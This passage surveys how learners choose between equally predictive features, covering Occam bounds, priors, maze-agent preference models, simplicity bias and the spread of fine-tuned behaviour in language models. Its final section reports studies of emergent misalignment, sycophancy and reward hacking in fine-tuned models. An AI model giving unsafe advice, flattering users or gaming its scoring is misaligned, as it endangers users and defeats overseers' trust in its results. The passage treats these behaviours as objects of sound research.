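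More examples help the learner reject irrelevant features, which eventually fail to match the labels, but not a perfect proxy, which always matches them. L1 is no better than L2 at rejecting a perfect proxy. When coin and wall agree in training and have scales of 1 and 2 respectively, the smallest possible sum of absolute weights is 0.5, and only a goal based entirely on the wall achieves it. L1 therefore gives the coin no share of the goal, whereas L2 gave it 1/5. If the scales are equal, L1 gives the same penalty to every division of the goal into non-negative shares, so it doesn't determine which feature the learner uses.

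### What Occam's razor guarantees

Occam's razor is the principle that simpler explanations are preferable when all else is equal. Blumer and colleagues (1987) proved a formal counterpart in *Occam's razor*, a paper on learning theory. An efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with any set of observations is also an efficient way to learn. Given enough random examples, its hypothesis will probably make few errors on new ones.

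A textbook chapter, also titled *Occam's Razor*, proves a version of the result by counting. Call a hypothesis bad if it gives the wrong answer in more than a fraction ε of situations. The probability that one bad hypothesis fits m independent random examples is at most (1 − ε)^m. If the learner chooses from N hypotheses, the probability that any bad one fits is at most N(1 − ε)^m. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

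m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Suppose a goal names three features that an object must have, and the designers want 99% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%. With 16 features, there are 560 such goals, and about 1,100 examples are enough. With 256 features, there are about 2.8 million goals, almost 5,000 times as many, but about 1,900 examples are enough. The number of examples less than doubles because the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of goals.

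The guarantee covers only new situations that come from the same source as the training examples. If every cross is red and every ring is blue, "red" makes no errors in such situations, so it isn't a bad hypothesis in the proof's sense. The theorem therefore can't show that a learner with a short, accurate goal has the intended one, or that it will behave as intended when given a blue cross.

The proof uses only the number of hypotheses, not their simplicity. A list of 560 complicated goals would give the same guarantee as a list of 560 simple ones, as long as it included a goal that fits the data. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann used this point to argue that the theorem does not justify a preference for simple hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reject parts of his argument but agree with that conclusion.

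They defend short descriptions on practical grounds instead. A learner can start with the shortest hypotheses and raise the length limit until one fits, without knowing in advance which goal is correct. A learner with an arbitrary list has no comparable way to ensure that the list contains the correct goal. Keinath-Esmail and Louis also point to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all learning methods do equally badly when averaged over every possible function. A preference for simplicity helps only if the target function is simple in the learner's language.

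### A new feature needs a new prior

The choice of language has a limited effect on the length of a description. A program can translate between any two general-purpose programming languages, so a goal's shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most about the length of the translator. This difference is negligible for a goal that takes millions of bits to describe, but it can determine the result for goals with short descriptions. In the earlier example, 9 bits were enough to move the intended goal from 3% to 94%.

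A prior over the old goals doesn't determine the weights of goals that use a new feature, even if it gives every old goal an exact weight. Suppose an agent that sees only shape gives each of its four goals a weight of 1/4, and then becomes able to see colour. It now has 16 goals, and four of them fit the original red-cross mazes. The table shows three ways to extend its prior.

| Prior over the 16 goals | Weight of "cross" | Total weight of the other fitting goals | Probability of "cross" after training |
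|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 goals that ignore colour share 90% equally, and the other 12 share 10% | 0.225 | 0.025 | 90% |
| The 6 goals that use at most one feature have equal weights, and the others have none | 1/6 | 1/6 | 50% |
| All 16 goals have equal weights | 1/16 | 3/16 | 25% |

Like the original prior, each of the three priors weights the four old goals equally. They differ in how much weight they give to goals that use colour, which the original prior did not include because the agent could see only shape.

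Adding distinctions can even change the probability of something the learner could already describe. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller consider someone who has no information about whether an object is colourful. If "colourful" is the only word available, treating both possibilities alike gives a probability of 1/2. If the person instead has the words "red", "blue" and "green", and calls an object colourful when at least one applies, seven of the eight combinations count as colourful, so the probability rises to 7/8 without any new evidence. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* gives a similar example in which dividing "not white" into "red" and "blue" lowers the probability of "white" to 1/3. It mentions that one could respond by accepting that a choice of vocabulary expresses a bias about how the world divides into kinds.

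Avoiding this dependence completely would make learning almost impossible. Halpern and Koller prove that a method that ignores irrelevant information, and whose conclusions never change with the representation, yields essentially no conclusions beyond what its premises logically imply. The rewards for red crosses and blue rings don't logically imply anything about the reward for a blue cross, so a learner using such a method could not form an expectation about it.

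Someone with specific beliefs can sometimes carry them over to a new representation. In Halpern and Koller's example, a person can express the same beliefs about an object's location in either of two coordinate systems, because both describe the same set of possible locations. But an agent that has only seen shape has no beliefs about colour to carry over, so its designers have to supply the missing part of the prior or let the architecture and training method determine it.

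## Which of several equally predictive features do neural networks use?

When several features predict the reward equally well, a trained network usually relies on some much more than others, often favouring the one it can extract most easily. Researchers have measured these preferences closely enough to predict most of an agent's choices in simple mazes. But the preferences can vary with the network, the way images encode colour, and even the random seed used in training. A similar question arises when developers retrain a language model on a narrow subject, because the new behaviour may stay within that subject or spread to others.

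### What 298 maze agents preferred

Brown and Young trained some agents to reach a single kind of object and others to reach one kind and then another, each for 3 million steps. They trained 108 agents without distractors and another 190 with them. They then ran every agent 100 times on each of the 276 test pairs. Some test objects were green or had one of two new shapes, and no agent had earned a reward for reaching these.

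The agents' choices were mostly consistent, as the earlier figure of 89.73% for held-out pairs shows. That figure covers all 298 agents, not only the 108 trained without distractors, and excludes near ties, where an agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

Among the agents trained without distractors, shape usually had more influence than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But the balance depended on the object. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a slight preference for diamonds.

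Earlier training also affected which features agents preferred. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and taught the agent less about the second goal's other feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Both agents finished training on the same task with the same rewards, so the final training data can't explain the difference.

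### How the fitted model works

Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It describes an object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape, so a red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and 0 elsewhere. The value of the object to the agent is

v(φ) = φ · Sw

Here w is a list of ten numbers that change during training, and S, the saliency matrix, is a fixed 10-by-10 matrix. Reaching nothing has value 0, so if the maze holds only this object, the agent reaches it with probability e^v / (1 + e^v).

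The model simulates training by changing w in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach its goal. A constant τ keeps the goal's value bounded, and in training without distractors the value settles at 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a value of about 1.43 and corresponds to reaching the goal 81% of the time.

Training therefore fixes only the value of the training goal. The settings of w that give it the value 1/τ form a hyperplane, a flat nine-dimensional space within the ten dimensions of w, and this hyperplane is the model's consistent set. Every training step moves w in the same direction, at right angles to the hyperplane, so w ends at the point on it nearest to where it started. S determines that direction and therefore which of the consistent goals the agent learns.

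If all values start at 0, training on a goal φ gives another object φ′ the value

v(φ′) = (1/τ) · (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. The fraction is the share of the training goal's value that passes to the new object. To calculate it, we need only the entries of SSᵀ for the features involved. Brown and Young's fitted values for four of the ten features are as follows.

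| | Red | Blue | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | −0.477 | −0.414 | 0.449 |
| Blue | −0.477 | 4.838 | −0.125 | 0.331 |
| Cross | −0.414 | −0.125 | 8.882 | −1.456 |
| Ring | 0.449 | 0.331 | −1.456 | 6.141 |

For any two objects, φ′ · SSᵀφ is the sum of four entries, which pair each feature of one object with each feature of the other. A red cross paired with itself gives 4.516 + 8.882 − 0.414 − 0.414 = 12.570. A blue cross paired with a red cross gives −0.477 − 0.125 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 7.866. The blue cross therefore gets 63% of the red cross's value (7.866/12.570), and a red ring gets 25%.

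In the fitted model, values start slightly below zero because an untrained agent doesn't pursue anything. The same shares then apply to the rise in the training goal's value. Training on red crosses alone gives these results.

| Object | Share of the rise | Value before training | Value after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 100% | −1.38 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | 63% | −1.19 | 0.57 |
| Red ring | 25% | −2.03 | −1.34 |
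| Blue ring | −13% | −1.84 | −2.20 |

If this agent later has to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, the model predicts that it will go to the cross in 87% of the episodes in which it reaches either one. If every goal that fits the training data had equal weight, the prediction would be 50%.

### Reading the saliency matrix as a prior

The formula for the value of a new object also appears in Bayesian statistics. Suppose the weights on the ten features have a normal prior with covariance matrix SSᵀ. When the learner finds out the value of one object, the learner's best estimate for any other object changes by exactly the share calculated above. The earlier minimum-norm solution is the special case in which the features don't affect one another and each feature's scale is its entry in S.

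SSᵀ can therefore serve as a measured prior over features. Its diagonal entries are 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for ring, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. The larger a feature's entry, the more readily an agent attaches value to that feature when it appears in a goal. The off-diagonal entries measure how training on one feature affects the value of another. For example, the entry for cross and ring is −1.456, so learning to seek crosses lowers the value of rings.

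The same model accounts for the effects of earlier training. An untrained agent gives a red cross a value of −1.38, so training on red crosses has to raise it by 2.82 to reach 1.43. If the agent trains on red diamonds first, the value of a red cross rises to −0.04, because both objects are red. Training on red crosses then has to add only 1.47, about half as much, and the cross shape gains correspondingly less. If the agent trains on blue diamonds first, later training on red crosses hardly changes the values of blue and diamond, so those preferences persist.

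Because SSᵀ is estimated from behaviour, it combines the effects of the network, the training method and the way the objects were drawn. It also only approximates any one agent. For an agent trained on red diamonds, the formula gives 47% of the rise to a red ring and 42% to a blue diamond, but the real agent strongly preferred red.

### How well the model predicts choices

The model uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents: 55 in S, plus τ and the starting value. With near ties again excluded, it correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.71% of test pairs. The figure was 79.03% when Brown and Young left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The model's error was only about 1% higher on training histories that the fit had not used, so it had not simply memorised the data.

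A simpler version of the model that considered only the last goal in training got 77.28% of the pairs right, which shows how much the earlier stage mattered. Another version that ignored the order of the two stages got 87.10% right, almost as many as the full model. Order therefore explains little of the overall variation, even though it matters when two goals share a feature.

The model adds up separate values for colour and shape, so it can't represent a goal such as "red and cross". Brown and Young tried a version with terms for combinations of features, and it predicted less well. But that version left out the effects of training one feature on the value of another, so the comparison doesn't show that agents never learn combined goals.

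All this evidence comes from one kind of convolutional network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only a single random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and the mazes it gets. They argue that the large number of related training histories partly makes up for this. But these training runs can't show how much two agents with the same history would differ.

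### The same training with a different seed

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) measured which feature agents use when colour and shape are equally predictive. They re-examined an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who had trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, the agents reliably went to the gem, which suggested that they had learned colour instead of shape.

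Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the original test shrank each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent received it, which made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. An agent might therefore choose the gem simply because it couldn't see the line. They built smaller mazes in which both objects were always visible, which also cut the time for one training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. They then trained 100 agents identically except for the random seed.

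With a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents went to the line and others to the yellow gem. Most still navigated well, so they differed in what they sought rather than in skill.

The explanation is that images store each pixel's colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow has high red and green numbers, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking only at the green numbers. To such an agent, a green line looks just like the original goal, so its apparent preference for shape is really a preference for a colour channel. An agent that uses the red numbers will go to the yellow gem instead. Both methods work equally well in training, and the seed influences which one the agent learns.

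To check this, the researchers trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. How strongly an agent preferred a green line to a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred a yellow gem to a red line (R² = 0.56), so colour channels are a large part of the explanation but not all of it. The researchers expected no such variation among agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one channel. Those agents still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

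A few agents behaved unlike any of the others. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

The yellow line gives the agent at least three features, because it can use the red and green channels separately as well as the shape, and the two channels always agree in training. A designer would count only two features, colour and shape. Brown and Young's red, green and blue objects each used a single channel, so their colours did not create this ambiguity.

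### Features that are easy to extract

Research on image classifiers had already suggested why networks use some predictive features rather than others. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images in which they controlled the shape, texture and colour of an object. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and measured how accurately a linear classifier could predict each feature from a network's internal activity. They call this accuracy the feature's decodability.

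Even before training, all three features were decodable above chance, colour most easily, then shape, then texture. The researchers next trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label perfectly. Colour was much more decodable than shape in networks trained on that pair, and shape was more decodable than texture in networks trained on those two. The order was the same as in the untrained networks. Training sometimes made the less decodable feature harder to decode than before, although that feature predicted every label.

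In a separate task, the network sometimes suppressed a hard feature in favour of an easy one that predicted the label less well. The inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list carried the easy feature, which a weighted sum could extract, and the other half carried the hard one, which required an "exclusive or" calculation that no single weighted sum can perform. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the accuracy of the easy one.

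Decodability measures what information a network contains, which isn't always what determines its answers. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested the answers directly in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, but the boundary needs four if the classes alternate in five bands.

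Researchers trained networks on data in which one simple feature and many complex features each predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features the networks used, they shuffled either the simple feature or all the complex ones among the examples, which removed any information those features carried about the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to 50%, the rate for guessing, while shuffling all the complex features made essentially no difference.

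The result also held for images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, and the networks relied entirely on the digit. They relied on the simplest feature even when noise limited it to 95% accuracy and each complex feature could have given 100%.

This pattern, known as simplicity bias, is more extreme than the minimum-norm solution, which divides the weight among all the features that agree. Under simplicity bias, adding a complex feature may have no effect on what the network learns, however well it predicts the label, but a new simple feature can replace all the features the network would otherwise have used. Early evidence came mostly from artificial datasets built to have clear features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later rigorously defined a feature and established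 the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

Ease of extraction depends on the images and the network, so it doesn't produce one fixed order of preference among features. Brown and Young attribute their agents' preference for shape to a known tendency of convolutional networks. But Hermann and Lampinen found that AlexNet and ResNet-50, which are also convolutional networks, favoured colour. The two studies used different tasks, images and training methods, so we can't tell which difference reversed the preference.

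### Narrow and general changes in language models

Suppose developers fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further) on medical questions with unsafe answers. Every example is both medical and unsafe, so "give unsafe medical advice" and "give unsafe advice" fit the data equally well. The model can use the subject of the question as a feature or ignore it. When narrow training of this kind leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

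Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far such behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on other subjects, such as cooking and do-it-yourself repairs (DIY). Another language model judged whether each answer was unsafe. Across many training settings, the rates of unsafe answers followed approximately the relationship

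Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. Suppose training raises the rate on medical questions from 50% to 84%, and the rate on DIY questions was 16% before that rise. The DIY rate then reaches about 36% with a slope of 0.63, or about 26% with a slope of 0.37.

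The steeper slope comes from experiments in which the researchers updated only a model's first three layers, and the shallower one from experiments in which they updated only the last three. In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the five models, updating only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with updating every layer. Changing the strength of weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights much as a ridge penalty does, altered the slope by at most 0.13. In these models, generalisation therefore depended more on which weights could change than on how strongly training favoured small weights.

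Sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, spread to new subjects almost completely whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues updated. They don't yet know why depth matters for unsafe advice. They could provoke unsafe answers most easily by adding a signal to the model's internal activity in the middle layers, but this did not explain the pattern.

Lines fitted on four models also predicted the behaviour of the fifth, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

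Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, which is another feature that is constant in training. They fine-tuned two models on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins in every answer, under 15 prompts each, producing 120 models. They measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under its training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts.

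Their explanation is that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt. Training under a prompt that brings out this persona should change behaviour everywhere, while training under a more unusual prompt should have a local effect. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. Greater distance correlated with narrower generalisation, on average at 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. These correlations leave roughly half of the variation unexplained in Qwen and two-thirds in Llama.

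As in the mazes, earlier training changed the effect of later training. When the researchers taught a model to mention goblins without a system prompt and then repeated the lesson under a particular prompt, its narrowness was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage. Some of this drop is unsurprising, because the model already mentioned goblins everywhere. But training first on a different behaviour also made the model apply what it learned next more broadly.

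Zhao and colleagues could also make a change narrower by adding a penalty during training whenever the model's answers under a reference persona moved away from its earlier answers. In reinforcement learning, the penalty reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model still became more accurate at the task. Like the penalty in Masked IRL, this one leaves the representation unchanged and gives the learner extra information about which goals to avoid.

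Another way to understand these results is that a model already contains several patterns of behaviour, and training changes how often it uses each one. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) writes this idealised model as a weighted sum:

π(y | x) = Σ w_i π_i(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, π_i is one pattern of behaviour and w_i is its weight. The starting weights work like a prior and determine the choice between patterns that give the same answers to every training prompt.

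Some apparent changes in a model's behavior may come from less obvious features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from emergent misalignment after only a few good examples. Much of this quick recovery depended on response length, a feature of the training data that nobody had meant to teach. Once the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

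Models that misbehave at similar rates can also differ in what they have learned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in how often they showed each kind. Predicting how often a model will misbehave on a new subject is therefore easier than predicting which goal best describes its behaviour.

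### Predicting the effect of an added feature

The fitted matrix from Brown and Young's mazes can be used to estimate the effect of letting an agent that sees only shape also see colour. A red ring receives 25% of the rise in value when the training goal is a red cross, but a black ring receives only 2% when the goal is a black cross. The same number of goals fits the training data in both cases, but colour matters much more when the cross is red.

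This kind of prediction works only for features the matrix already covers. To fill in a row for a new feature, the designer must train agents that perceive it and observe their choices. Brown and Young show that such a matrix can use the behavior of agents trained in one stage to predict that of agents trained in two, which could save some of this work, but they did not test it on a new kind of network or a feature left out of the fit.

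A designer can measure decodability before any training. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, ranking features by decodability correctly put colour above shape and shape above texture. But decodability gives only a ranking, and when two channels are equally easy to extract, it can't predict which one a particular agent will use, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents show. A designer can then at best estimate what share of agents will learn each goal.

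Estimating that share takes many training runs, and rare outcomes take far more. If one agent in 500 learns an unusual goal, 100 runs have an 18% chance of producing at least one example. A 95% chance requires about 1,500 runs. That is feasible for a small maze agent that trains in 40 minutes, but not for a large language model.
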